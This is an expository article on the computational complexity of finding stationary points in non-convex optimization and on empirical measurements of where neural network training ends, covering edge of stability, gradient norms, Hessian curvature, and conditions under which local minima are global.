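The class PLS ("polynomial local search") covers problems defined by two fast programs. One computes a score for each of finitely many states, and the other computes a neighbour for each state. The task is to find a state whose neighbour does not have a lower score. Moving from neighbour to neighbour always ends at such a state, because the score falls with each move, but with 2ⁿ states the path can be exponentially long. CLS ("continuous local search") is the part of PLS where the states are points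 in a bounded region and both programs compute continuous functions. Most researchers believe that CLS is strictly smaller than PLS and that neither class is solvable in polynomial time.

Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, proved that finding an epsilon-stationary point in unconstrained space is PLS-complete in every dimension from two upwards. This means that the problem belongs to the class PLS and that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PLS. The result holds even if the algorithm can read the program that computes f and its gradient, so it does not depend on an oracle hiding information.

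Finding a stationary point belongs to PLS because gradient descent is a local search, with the loss as the score and the next iterate as the neighbour. The hardness proof starts from a problem with 2ⁿ numbered nodes, each pointing to another node, where the task is to find the end of a chain of pointers to higher numbers. Hollender and Zampetakis represent the chains as valleys in a plane, so that moving down a valley follows a chain. Maxima are also stationary points, so the construction has to place them at solutions too.

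This is consistent with gradient descent's bound of 2·L·Delta/epsilon² steps. In complexity theory, "polynomial time" means polynomial in the number of digits of the input, and epsilon = 10^(−k) has about k digits. The bound grows as 10^(2k), which is exponential in k. With L = 10 and Delta = 1, the bound is 200,000 steps at k = 2 and 2 × 10²¹ at k = 10. PLS-completeness makes it unlikely that any method needs only polynomially many steps in k.

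For methods that only query values and gradients, Hollender and Zampetakis prove this limit without relying on a conjecture. They show that in two dimensions such methods need on the order of 1/epsilon queries, the same order that trapping methods take. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore multiplies the number of queries by ten.

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding second-order stationary points in unconstrained space is also PLS-complete. Avoiding strict saddles therefore does not move the problem into a harder complexity class, which is consistent with the finding that it adds only logarithmic factors to the number of gradient evaluations.

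The proof by Kontogiannis and colleagues needs a new rule for choosing neighbours. Suppose a function equals x²y − xy near the origin, and a search moves between neighbouring points of a grid with spacing 1. The origin is a strict saddle with curvature −1, but the function is zero there and at all four neighbours, so the search finds no lower point and stops. The new rule adds moves along directions of negative curvature, which lower the function's value at such points.

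### Constraints change the picture

Constraints make approximate first-order points easier to find, assuming that CLS is smaller than PLS. In 2022, Fearnley and colleagues showed that finding such a point over a polytope is CLS-complete. The point may lie on the boundary, with the loss still falling in a direction that the constraints block. In two dimensions, the search takes order epsilon^(−1/2) queries with constraints, compared with epsilon^(−1) without them. At epsilon = 0.0001, that is about 100 queries instead of 10,000.

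For second-order points, the answer depends on which definition is used. The weaker one checks curvature only along the constraint boundaries the point lies on, while the stronger one also covers directions that leave those boundaries. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* settles most of the cases.

| Goal | Whole space | Polytope |
|---|---|---|
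| first-order point | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| second-order point, weaker definition | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| second-order point, stronger definition | the same, as there are no walls | PLS-complete in any fixed dimension, but hard even to check when the dimension can grow |

All entries are for two or more dimensions. In 2024, Kontogiannis and colleagues listed the constrained second-order problem simply as NP-hard, but the newer results show that this description was not precise enough.

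The problem is hard even for functions on the unit square whose approximate first-order points all lie at least 1/12 away from the boundary. At those points, both definitions agree with the ordinary one up to constant factors, so the boundary does not cause the hardness. The construction again turns chains of pointers into valleys. Joining these valleys to the edges of the square creates unwanted stationary points, but each has a direction of clearly negative curvature. A first-order method may stop at one of these saddles, while a second-order method has to continue to the end of a chain. Avoiding saddles therefore seems to make the problem harder on a bounded region.

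As in the unconstrained case, the hardness result applies to very small tolerances. With 2ⁿ nodes, epsilon shrinks as 2^(−4n), so a chain problem with a million nodes corresponds to an epsilon of about 10⁻²⁴, ignoring constants.

### A barrier for continuous update rules

Gradient descent with a fixed step size computes the next point as a continuous function of the current one, and any point that it barely moves has a small gradient. The same 2026 paper shows that, unless PLS = CLS, no efficiently computable, continuous update rule can guarantee that every point it moves by less than a constant times epsilon is second-order stationary. If such a rule existed, finding second-order points would reduce to finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map. The problem would then belong to the class PPAD, and the problems in both PPAD and PLS are exactly those in CLS.

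The function (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, shows why a local minimum is difficult to guarantee. A rule that moves downhill goes left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the rule is continuous, it cannot move from 0, although the curvature there is −4. The rule that replaces x by (x + 1)/2 is continuous and always converges to the minimum at 1, but it moves uphill from the minimum at −1. Writing such a rule for a general function would require knowing a minimum in advance.

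At a boundary, the weaker definition rules out continuous methods even without a conjecture. Suppose the function to be minimised on the unit square is minus one quarter of the squared distance from the centre. For any epsilon below 1/4, only the four corners satisfy the weaker definition, since no direction there runs along both walls. Points just inside a corner fail. A continuous rule that maps the square to itself has a fixed point, which would have to be a corner. By continuity, the rule would then barely move the nearby points that fail.

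The barrier applies only to deterministic rules. Perturbed gradient descent escapes it because its jumps are random.

### Cubic polynomials with no reachable stationary point

Ahmadi and Hall show that, for cubic polynomials, it can be hard to find a point where the gradient norm is below even a large bound. If no coefficient exceeds c in absolute value, the gradient norm at the origin is at most c·√n, where n is the number of variables. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a point with gradient norm at most c·n^(1/2−η) for any fixed η > 0, even on cubics that have an exact stationary point with every coordinate equal to −1, 0 or 1. For a million variables and η = 0.1, the bound at the origin is 1,000·c, and the bound that no such algorithm can guarantee is about 250·c.

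The hard polynomials have the form

w₁·q₁(x) + w₂·q₂(x) + …,

where the equations q₁(x) = 0, q₂(x) = 0 and so on have a common solution only if a given graph has a clique of a given size. The derivative with respect to w₁ is q₁(x), so the gradient can vanish only at a solution. If there is no clique, some of the q's are always far enough from zero to matter. Using many copies of the equations, each with its own w's, makes the gradient large everywhere.

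Sometimes just writing down an answer takes too long. Ahmadi and Hall choose the equations x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₁² + 1, x₃ = x₂² + 1 and so on, whose solution begins 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, with the number of digits roughly doubling each time. With 100 variables, half of them x's, the 50th number has about 100 trillion digits. Even for points with a gradient norm of √n/4, the number of digits needed grows exponentially with n.

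Gradient descent's bound does not apply to these cubics. Their Hessians grow without limit, so they have no finite L, and their values have no lower bound, so Delta is infinite. For example, w·(x² − 1) has stationary points at (w, x) = (0, ±1). If gradient descent starts at the origin, x stays at zero and w increases by eta at every step, so the loss falls forever while the gradient norm stays at 1.

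Ahmadi and Hall also consider polynomials of degree six that have a lower bound. An approximate stationary point then always exists, but finding one within distance 2ⁿ of the origin is NP-hard at the same accuracy. This result is again compatible with the gradient bound. If the graph has no clique of the required size, the gradient norm stays above some positive constant throughout that ball. A steepest-descent path from the origin must then travel at least 2ⁿ to leave the ball, and the loss falls by at least that constant per unit of distance. Delta is therefore exponentially large in n, and so is the number of steps that the bound allows.

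The problem can remain hard even when every stationary point is a global minimum. Ahmadi and Hall's functions of the form e^w·q(x) have gradients that are easy to make small, and some of these functions are guaranteed to have stationary points, all of them global minima. But a fast algorithm for finding one exactly would also find large cliques hidden in random graphs, a task that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

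## Do neural networks meet the assumptions, and where does their training end?

Many neural networks violate the smoothness assumptions behind the convergence theorems. Some losses have kinks, and training often raises the curvature to the largest value at which the step size is still stable. In several large runs, the loss levelled off even though the gradient norm did not approach zero. Measurements of how much negative curvature remains conflict.

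### Losses with kinks

The small network from earlier has loss f(u, v) = ½·(v·ReLU(u) − 1)². The gradient of f is (0, 0) for u just below zero and close to (−v, 0) for u just above zero. It therefore jumps by |v| over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L exists.

This network also has bad local minima. Wherever u is negative, the loss is constant at 1/2, although the global minimum is 0. Every such point is a local minimum and passes the second-order test at every tolerance. If the initial sign of u is random, half of all runs start in this region and never move. Larger networks have many units, so a single inactive one does not stop training.

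Kinks also make the epsilon-stationary condition unsuitable as a goal, because on a function like |x| a method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum without reaching an epsilon-stationary point. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, describe an alternative that goes back to a 1977 paper by Goldstein. A point x is (delta, epsilon)-stationary if there is a random point y such that

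- y is never farther than delta from x,
- y equals x on average, and
- the average of ∇f(y) has norm at most epsilon.

Here delta is a distance. On |x|, every point closer than delta to the minimum qualifies, because the slopes on the two sides cancel. The definition is still first-order. The peak of −|x| qualifies for the same reason, and so does every ordinary saddle point, since y may equal x.

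In 2023 Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona showed that order

Delta·G²/(delta·epsilon³)

noisy gradients are enough to find such a point, where G bounds the typical size of a noisy gradient. Their method replaces smoothness with random step lengths. Suppose it plans to move from x by a vector s, and multiplies s by a random number a, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives

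E[f(x + a·s) − f(x)] = E[∇f(x + a·s)·s].

The expected change in the loss therefore equals the expected product of a gradient and the planned step, with no error term involving L.

The method divides the run into windows, each covering a distance of about delta. Within a window, its steps do nearly as well as always moving against the window's average gradient, even though that average isn't available until the window ends. Matching that to within epsilon takes order G²/epsilon² steps per window. If the average gradient is longer than epsilon, the window lowers f by order delta·epsilon, which is a slope of epsilon over a distance of delta. There can be at most order Delta/(delta·epsilon) such windows, so the total is order Delta·G²/(delta·epsilon³) gradients. With Delta = G = 1 and delta = epsilon = 0.01, this is 100 million gradients, ignoring constants.

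The same rate also applies to smooth losses. If f is L-smooth, the gradient at x differs from the average of nearby gradients by at most L·delta, so setting delta = epsilon/L gives the epsilon^(−4) rate of SGD. If the Hessian is also rho-Lipschitz, the difference is at most rho·delta²/2, and setting delta = sqrt(epsilon/rho) gives a rate of epsilon^(−3.5). The 2026 theorems on Adam with heavy-tailed noise also bound averages of nearby gradients.

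Tran and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 50,000 steps using random step lengths. The running total of the gradient–step products closely followed the total change in the loss. With random step lengths, the two are equal on average for any differentiable loss, so this result mainly confirms that sampling noise was too small to hide the equality.

### How fast the gradient changes during training

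Many language models use smooth activation functions, so their losses have no kinks. These losses still have no global L, because multiplying the weights of successive layers makes the curvature grow without limit, as in the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2. The (L0, L1) condition from earlier allows for some of this growth. But the descent argument only requires knowing how fast the gradient changes near the path that training takes.

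Tran and colleagues estimated this by computing the gradient of the same minibatch before and after each step and dividing the change by the length of the step. They did so for GPT-2, for the language model BERT, and for the image classifier ResNet-18 on two data sets. The ratios stayed bounded but were in many cases between 10³ and 10⁶.

Such values make the worst-case bounds useless as predictions. With Delta = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, the bound for exact gradients is 200 million steps if L = 10³ and 200 billion if L = 10⁶. The GPT-2 runs lasted one million steps, and their gradients were noisy.

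The ratio also rose whenever the step size fell, so Tran and colleagues repeated the experiments with a constant step size. In most of these experiments, the ratio dropped at first, then rose and levelled off.

They also checked whether the loss was still falling in the direction of each step at the point where the step ended. They got an unbiased estimate of this slope by taking the dot product of the step and the gradient of a fresh minibatch at the new point. In almost every deep-learning experiment the slope was uphill on average, although the loss fell over the run. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text collection, where the slope became uphill when they shuffled the data.

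Tran and colleagues conclude that the standard smooth analysis does not explain the success of training, but the measurement alone does not quite establish this. On c·x²/2, a gradient step of size eta passes the minimum and ends on an uphill slope if eta·c is above 1, yet the loss still falls as long as eta·c is below 2. An uphill slope therefore indicates that steps overshoot, as on a path that bounces between the walls of a narrow valley, but whether the descent inequality fails depends on how far they overshoot.

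### The edge of stability

The descent inequality guarantees progress only if L is below 2/eta. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically runs at this limit, a regime they called the edge of stability. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, rises until it reaches about 2/eta and then stays close to that value. The loss goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer stretches.

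Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used a step size of 2/30, so the limit on the sharpness was 30. A ReLU network exceeded the limit and still trained successfully. A tanh network also trained, but one without activation functions diverged.

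On a quadratic function, curvature above 2/eta makes each overshoot larger than the last, but on other functions the overshoots can stay bounded. For example, the minima of x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 have sharpness 2, so gradient descent with eta = 1.1 cannot settle at them. From a start at (1, 0.5), x shrinks to zero and y ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. The gradient norm then stays at about 0.27, although the loss stays within 0.03 of its minimum. With eta = 0.9, gradient descent converges from the same starting point.

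Ahn and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point does not converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2/eta. The proof uses the same stable manifold theorem that rules out convergence to strict saddles, because too much positive curvature also pushes the iterates away in at least one direction.

Sometimes there is no stationary point to converge to. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall size of some weights w, so the gradient of the data loss with respect to w is perpendicular to w. A weight-decay penalty gamma·‖w‖² in the training objective adds 2·gamma·w to this gradient. The two terms are perpendicular and cannot cancel, so the gradient norm is at least 2·gamma·‖w‖. With gamma = 0.0001 and weights of norm 100, it is at least 0.02 whatever the data. In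 practice, normalisation layers include a small constant to avoid division by zero. Ahn and colleagues note that stationary points then exist, but only at tiny weights, where the sharpness is very large.

### Does language-model training run at the edge?

Language models normally train with minibatches and with AdamW, which rescales every coordinate, so comparing the ordinary sharpness with 2/eta is not enough to tell whether training is at the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested for the edge by simulation. At each saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and added just enough positive curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They then ran the optimiser on this approximation with a range of step sizes and recorded the smallest that made it diverge. If that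 step size was within about 10% of the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Training was often at the edge, but there were two main exceptions:

- After a large enough cut in the step size, the run left the edge and did not return. After smaller cuts, the critical step size could fall again until the run was back at the edge.
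- Below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed bounded at every step size tested once the early phase of training was over.

Very large step sizes took training beyond the edge. With a peak step size of 0.04, the critical step size averaged only about a tenth of the one in use, and the final loss was higher.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, reach a different conclusion about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They then ran quadratic approximations from several checkpoints with different step sizes and batch sizes, repeating each combination with ten orderings of the data. At all three batch sizes, training was within a factor of 2 of instability. At batch size 1,024, the step size alone set the stability limit. At 1 and 64, the limit came from noise,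 so reducing the batch size could also make the approximation diverge.

Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the length of the simulations. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for at most 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens at a batch size of 256. Meterez and colleagues ran theirs for up to 300 million tokens, long enough for a slow instability to appear.

Both groups found that training runs leave the edge of stability as the step size decays. The standard descent argument therefore fits the end of a typical run better than the middle.

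### What happens to the gradient norm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, examined two large training runs. One trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on the ImageNet photograph collection, and the other trained the language model Transformer-XL on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both, the training loss stabilised but the weights did not reach a point where the gradient is zero.

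To explain this, Zhang and colleagues study the distribution of the weights over time instead of the weights at each step. In the example with eta = 1.1, y never stops moving, but it spends half its time near 0.81 and half near 1.12. This distribution does not change from step to step, so neither does the average loss. They prove that the distribution of the weights approximately approaches such a steady state. The theorem explains how the loss can level off without the weights reaching a stationary point, but the steady average loss may still be high.

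Tran and colleagues tracked the gradient norm in four settings, using both AdamW and SGD with momentum. They computed it separately from the minibatch gradients used for training.

| Model and data | Length or schedule of the run | Data used for the gradient | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 200 passes through the data | whole training set | fell |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | step size cut tenfold every 30 passes | whole training set | rose |
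| BERT, 110 million parameters, web text | 1 million steps | batch of 100,000 | fell with AdamW |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, the Pile | 1 million steps | batch of 100,000 | hardly fell |

Because the loss kept improving in the ImageNet and GPT-2 runs, Tran and colleagues suggest that epsilon-stationarity may be the wrong convergence criterion for deep learning.

Sampling noise could account for part of the GPT-2 result. The squared norm of a gradient estimated from n examples exceeds the true squared norm by sigma²/n on average, so the estimated norm levels off near sigma/√n even if the true gradient keeps shrinking. With sigma = 10 and n = 100,000, that level is about 0.03. Sampling noise does not explain the ImageNet result, because those gradients were computed on the whole training set.

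A simple model shows how a gradient norm can stay high while the loss falls. Suppose SGD with noise variance sigma² runs on c·x²/2. Once it has settled, the average squared gradient is

eta·c·sigma²/(2 − eta·c),

and the average loss is eta·sigma²/(2·(2 − eta·c)). If eta·c = 1, these equal sigma² and eta·sigma²/2. Now cut the step size tenfold and let the curvature rise tenfold, so that eta·c is still 1. The loss falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the average squared gradient does not change. In the ImageNet runs, the measured rate of gradient change did rise at each cut in the step size.

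Normalisation layers are another possible explanation. If the output does not depend on the size of the weights w, halving w doubles the gradient with respect to w. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so the gradient norm can rise while the predictions stay the same. Tran and colleagues did not test either explanation.

More generally, if the gradient along a direction has size g and the curvature stays constant at c, the loss could fall by g²/(2c) along that direction. For g = 1 and c = 1,000, the possible decrease is only 0.0005. For g = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.5, although it would require moving a distance of 1,000. The gradient norm alone is therefore a poor measure of how much further the loss could fall.

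### How to measure negative curvature

A network's Hessian is far too large to store, so researchers estimate its extreme eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products. They often use the Lanczos method, which improves on the power method by combining all the vectors it computes. Two kinds of error push the estimate of the smallest eigenvalue in opposite directions.

An unfinished search for the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue can overestimate it, because vᵀHv is at least as large as that eigenvalue for any unit vector v. Finding a v that makes vᵀHv negative therefore proves that negative curvature exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

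Estimating the Hessian from too little data tends to make its smallest eigenvalue too negative. Suppose a data set has two examples, whose Hessians are diagonal with entries (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is zero, so the full loss has no curvature, but the Hessian of either example alone has an eigenvalue of −1. In general, the smallest eigenvalue of a minibatch Hessian is on average at or below that of the full Hessian, because it is measured along the direction of lowest curvature for that particular minibatch.

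Cai and colleagues compared the curvature of the loss on ten minibatches at the same checkpoint. The directions of largest positive curvature were similar across the minibatches, while those of most negative curvature were nearly perpendicular to one another. Strongly negative curvature on one minibatch was therefore mostly due to the particular examples in it.

### How much negative curvature remains

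To avoid this bias, Cai and colleagues drew a fresh minibatch for every step of their search, so that the sampling errors tended to cancel. They measured curvature in AdamW's rescaled coordinates, which changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative. After warm-up, when the step size had reached its peak, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth as large in magnitude as the most positive one. But some negative curvature was present throughout pre-training, so these checkpoints were not near a minimum that curves upward in every direction.

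For plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, the largest curvature is 2/eta. If the most negative curvature is a tenth of that in size, a quadratic model multiplies an offset along that direction by 1.2 at every step, so the offset grows tenfold in about 13 steps. Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation diverges at every step size unless they compensate for the negative curvature, while real training remains stable. The curvature must therefore change as the weights move, before the offset becomes large. Cai and colleagues call this combination of stable training and mild negative curvature the "edge of convexity".

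Cai and colleagues' estimate could miss some negative curvature. Their search takes 50 steps for the larger models, and a direction with a tenth of the largest curvature grows by a factor of at most 1.1 per step on average, or about 117 in total. The search can detect such a direction only if it accounts for nearly 2% of the starting vector's length. A random vector in 787 million dimensions typically has only about 0.004% of its length along any one direction. Cai and colleagues start from the optimiser's momentum, which may have a much larger share along the relevant direction, but their accuracy theorem only assumes that this share is large enough.

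Meterez and colleagues also used rescaled coordinates but obtained a very different result. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a Hessian averaged over 10 million tokens. At batch size 64, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones, and at 1,024 they were considerably larger. Sampling bias is an unlikely cause, because using 100 million tokens did not significantly change the spectrum.

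Adam's rescaling may explain the large negative eigenvalues. Their directions lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of each of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that are almost never active. These neurons receive almost no gradient, so Adam's estimate of their typical gradient size shrinks towards zero. Adam divides by this estimate, and dividing a curvature of −10⁻⁶ by 10⁻⁸ gives −100. The large negative eigenvalues may therefore correspond to directions that hardly affect the original loss.

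Cai and colleagues guarded against a related distortion by discarding about 6% of their test sequences, mainly because those sequences contained rare tokens. Momentum is also close to zero for inactive neurons, so a search that starts from the momentum could miss the directions that Meterez and colleagues found. The two groups used different architectures and different weight decay. Until someone applies both methods to the same checkpoints, the limit of a tenth is best treated as specific to one measurement procedure.

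### The largest model measured

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They report "extremely large negative eigenvalues", but this is weak evidence of where that model's training ended. They used 64-token sequences from WikiText-2. OpenAI has not published the training data, so this is the Hessian of a different loss from the one that training minimised. Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative.

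The computation was also rough. Granziol and Juarev used ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten representative values for 120 billion eigenvalues. They approximated each Hessian-vector product by moving the weights a distance of 10⁻⁴ in opposite directions and comparing the gradients. Such a move, spread evenly over all the parameters, changes each one by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away for weights of 0.01 or more. They saw no obvious artefacts of low precision, but ten steps give little evidence on which to judge.

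### A plateau beside a saddle

Small models allow more detailed measurements. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a transformer with 600,000 parameters on an artificial lookup task. Each input string has K possible answers, and a short code after the string selects the correct one. The model first learns which K answers belong to a string but ignores the code, so it assigns them equal probability. Its loss stays near log K (about 3.0 for K = 20). After a few thousand steps it learns to use the code, and the loss drops sharply to nearly zero.

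For K = 20, the largest Hessian eigenvalue on the plateau was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the plateau lay near a saddle rather than a local minimum. Successive changes in the weights were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. When the loss dropped, the cosine similarity rose to about 0.8. After the loss had converged, the smallest eigenvalue was about +0.0001. Stopping the run on the plateau because the loss was no longer improving would have produced a model that ignored half of its task.

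Larger step sizes delayed the model's escape. At a fixed batch size, raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.002 increased the escape time from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the model never escaped during the run. With plain gradient descent near a single saddle, by contrast, larger steps shorten the escape. Sahasrabudhe proposes that gradient noise mostly pushes the weights along steep directions that don't lead out, which makes it harder to follow the shallow way out. The experiments did not measure the direction of the noise, and most of them used a single random seed.

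Plain gradient descent would have needed far longer. With a step size of 0.001, an offset along a direction with curvature −0.005 takes about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The model was trained with AdamW, whose rescaling can greatly speed up movement along shallow directions.

The negative eigenvalue is more certain than the positive one. Its estimate changed little between batches of 256 and 2,048 examples, whereas a pure sampling effect would have shrunk with the larger batch. The evidence that the run ended at a true local minimum is weaker, because the search for negative curvature may not have finished. Sahasrabudhe used 50 steps of power iteration. If, as is usual, the Hessian was shifted by its largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues were like those at the plateau, 50 steps would amplify a direction of curvature −0.005 by only about 9% relative to a flat one, so the search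 could easily miss milder negative curvature. Repeating it with up to 200 steps did not change the sign, but even 200 steps would amplify that direction by only about 43%.

### Why training stops where it does

The large runs ended on a schedule, not when they passed a gradient test. Cai and colleagues' standard schedule raises the step size during the first 4% of the steps and lowers it during the last 20%. Meterez and colleagues gradually reduced the step size to a tenth of its peak and stopped after 3 billion tokens. Tran and colleagues fixed the number of steps or passes through the data in advance.

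A falling step size can flatten the loss curve even if the weights are far from a stationary point. Smaller steps reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise, which produces a drop late in the run. They also slow movement along shallow directions, so the weights may almost stop moving before they reach the lowest point along those directions.

The measurements of Meterez and colleagues suggest that their runs still had some way to go. They fitted the final losses of their best-tuned runs with the formula

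2.502 + A/T^γ,

where T measures the length of training and A is a constant. In nearly all cases the exponent γ was close to 1. According to this fit, doubling the length of a run would roughly halve the gap between its loss and 2.502.

They also examined which directions could still lower the loss at the end of training. They used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters, and which never has negative eigenvalues. They ranked its eigenvectors from largest curvature to smallest and found that the possible reduction in loss along the i-th direction fell slowly, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If an exponent of −0.2 held across 10 million directions, the 100,000 with the largest curvature would account for only about 2.5% of the total possible reduction, and the rest would be spread across millions of shallower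 directions.

Negative curvature seems to matter little for the loss at this stage. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation based on the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, and continued training on that. Starting 90% of the way through a run, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the token budget, compared with at most 1.9% when starting halfway through. The approximation was much less accurate when the step size stayed constant and the evaluation used averaged weights, so the result may depend on the decaying schedule.

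## How should a claim that training converges be read?

People who train models often say that training has "converged" when the loss curve is flat. A reader needs further assumptions or measurements to conclude that the weights have reached a minimum or that the model has learned its task.

| Statement | What it takes to get there from the row above |
|---|---|
| The loss curve is flat | |
| The gradient is small | exact gradients, a smooth loss and a step size that has not become tiny, or a direct measurement on enough data |
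| The curvature is nearly non-negative | a Lipschitz Hessian and random perturbations, or a thorough search for negative curvature |
| A local minimum is nearby | a proof that this loss has the strict-saddle property |
| The training loss is near its global minimum | a proof that every local minimum of this loss is global |
| The loss on new data is low | enough data for the training loss to track the expected loss |
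| The model behaves as wanted | a loss that measures the wanted behaviour, and inputs in use that resemble those in training |

Gradient descent with exact gradients and a step size eta of at most 1/L lowers the loss by at least eta·g²/2 per step, where g is the gradient norm and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. If eta = 0.1 and the loss falls by less than 0.000005 per step, g is at most 0.01. If a schedule has cut eta to 0.00001, the same decrease only guarantees that g is at most 1.

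A statement in the table can also be true when the ones above it are false. For example, the loss kept improving in the GPT-2 runs described earlier, although the gradient norm hardly fell.

### When a small gradient implies a low loss

A function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant mu > 0 if

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2·mu·(f(x) − f*) for every x,

where f* is the lowest value the loss can approach. Rearranging gives

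f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2·mu).

Every stationary point is then a global minimum, and a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss, though how close to optimal depends on mu. A gradient norm of 0.01 guarantees a loss within 0.0005 of f* if mu is 0.1, but only within 50 if mu is one millionth.

The inequality also speeds up gradient descent. A step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which the inequality makes at least mu/L times the remaining gap. The gap therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, and the guarantee covers the last iterate. With L = 10, Delta = 1 and mu = 0.1, about 760 steps bring the loss within 0.0005 of f*. Without the inequality, the bound was 200,000 steps just to reach a gradient norm of 0.01.

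Nonconvex functions can satisfy the inequality. The curvature of x² + 3·sin²(x) ranges from −4 to 8, but its only stationary point is the minimum at 0, and the inequality holds with mu = 0.17. But as Ma notes, the inequality fails for any loss with saddle points. For example, no positive mu works for x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a saddle at the origin.

In neural networks the inequality may hold in one region and fail in another. For the small ReLU loss f(u, v) = ½·(v·ReLU(u) − 1)², a short calculation gives

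‖∇f‖² = 2·(u² + v²)·f wherever u > 0.

The inequality therefore holds in any part of this region where u² + v² stays above some positive mu. The sum u² + v² is at least 2 along the curve of global minima, where uv = 1, but only about 0.0002 near u = v = 0.01. The inequality fails altogether in the flat region where u is negative.

Theorems about larger networks often assume the inequality. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a version that sums squared gradient norms over the layers, and cites earlier work linking it to heavily over-parameterised networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit the data. Proving that the inequality holds throughout a training run is harder. According to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025), most proofs that gradient descent shrinks the gap by a constant factor per step on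 such networks need infinitesimal steps, infinite width, a special initialisation or a particular loss function.

Tran and colleagues measured a different condition that can also link gradients to loss. They took the final weights x* of an earlier run as a reference and computed the ratio

(sum of ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x*)) / (sum of f(x_t) − f(x*))

over a new run. For a convex function the ratio is at least 1. If it is only K, for some positive K, the usual convex analysis still bounds the average loss relative to f(x*), but the bound is 1/K times as large. The ratio stayed above 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT. For GPT-2 it was negative, so the argument breaks down there. Even a favourable ratio compares the run only with where another run ended, which may not be close to the global minimum.

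### Losses whose local minima are all global

For some problems, researchers have proved that every local minimum is global. In matrix completion, one knows some entries of a matrix and wants the rest, as when predicting film ratings from the ratings people have already given. The matrix has low rank, meaning that it is a product of two thin matrices, and the loss measures how badly a candidate product fits the known entries. *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) proves that every local minimum of a suitable loss fits the known entries exactly and recovers the whole matrix. ("Spurious" minima are local minima that are not global.)

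The simplest case shows why. Suppose that we know every entry of the matrix zzᵀ and minimise

f(x) = ½‖xxᵀ − zzᵀ‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. Let x be a stationary point, choose the sign of z so that x·z is not negative, and write N for the error xxᵀ − zzᵀ and v for x − z. Because the gradient at x is zero, the Hessian H satisfies

vᵀHv = ‖v‖⁴ − 3‖N‖².

Also, ‖v‖⁴ is at most 2‖N‖², so vᵀHv is at most −‖N‖². This bound is negative unless x reproduces the matrix, so at any other stationary point x the loss curves downward along the line towards the right answer, and x is a strict saddle.

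The argument uses only sums of squares over the entries, so it still works when some entries are missing if the known ones give a good estimate of those sums. *Matrix Completion and Related Problems via Strong Duality* (2017) lists the conditions as enough observed entries and an "incoherent" matrix, roughly one whose content is spread out. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is not incoherent. If that entry is missing, the observed entries are all zero and no method can recover it.

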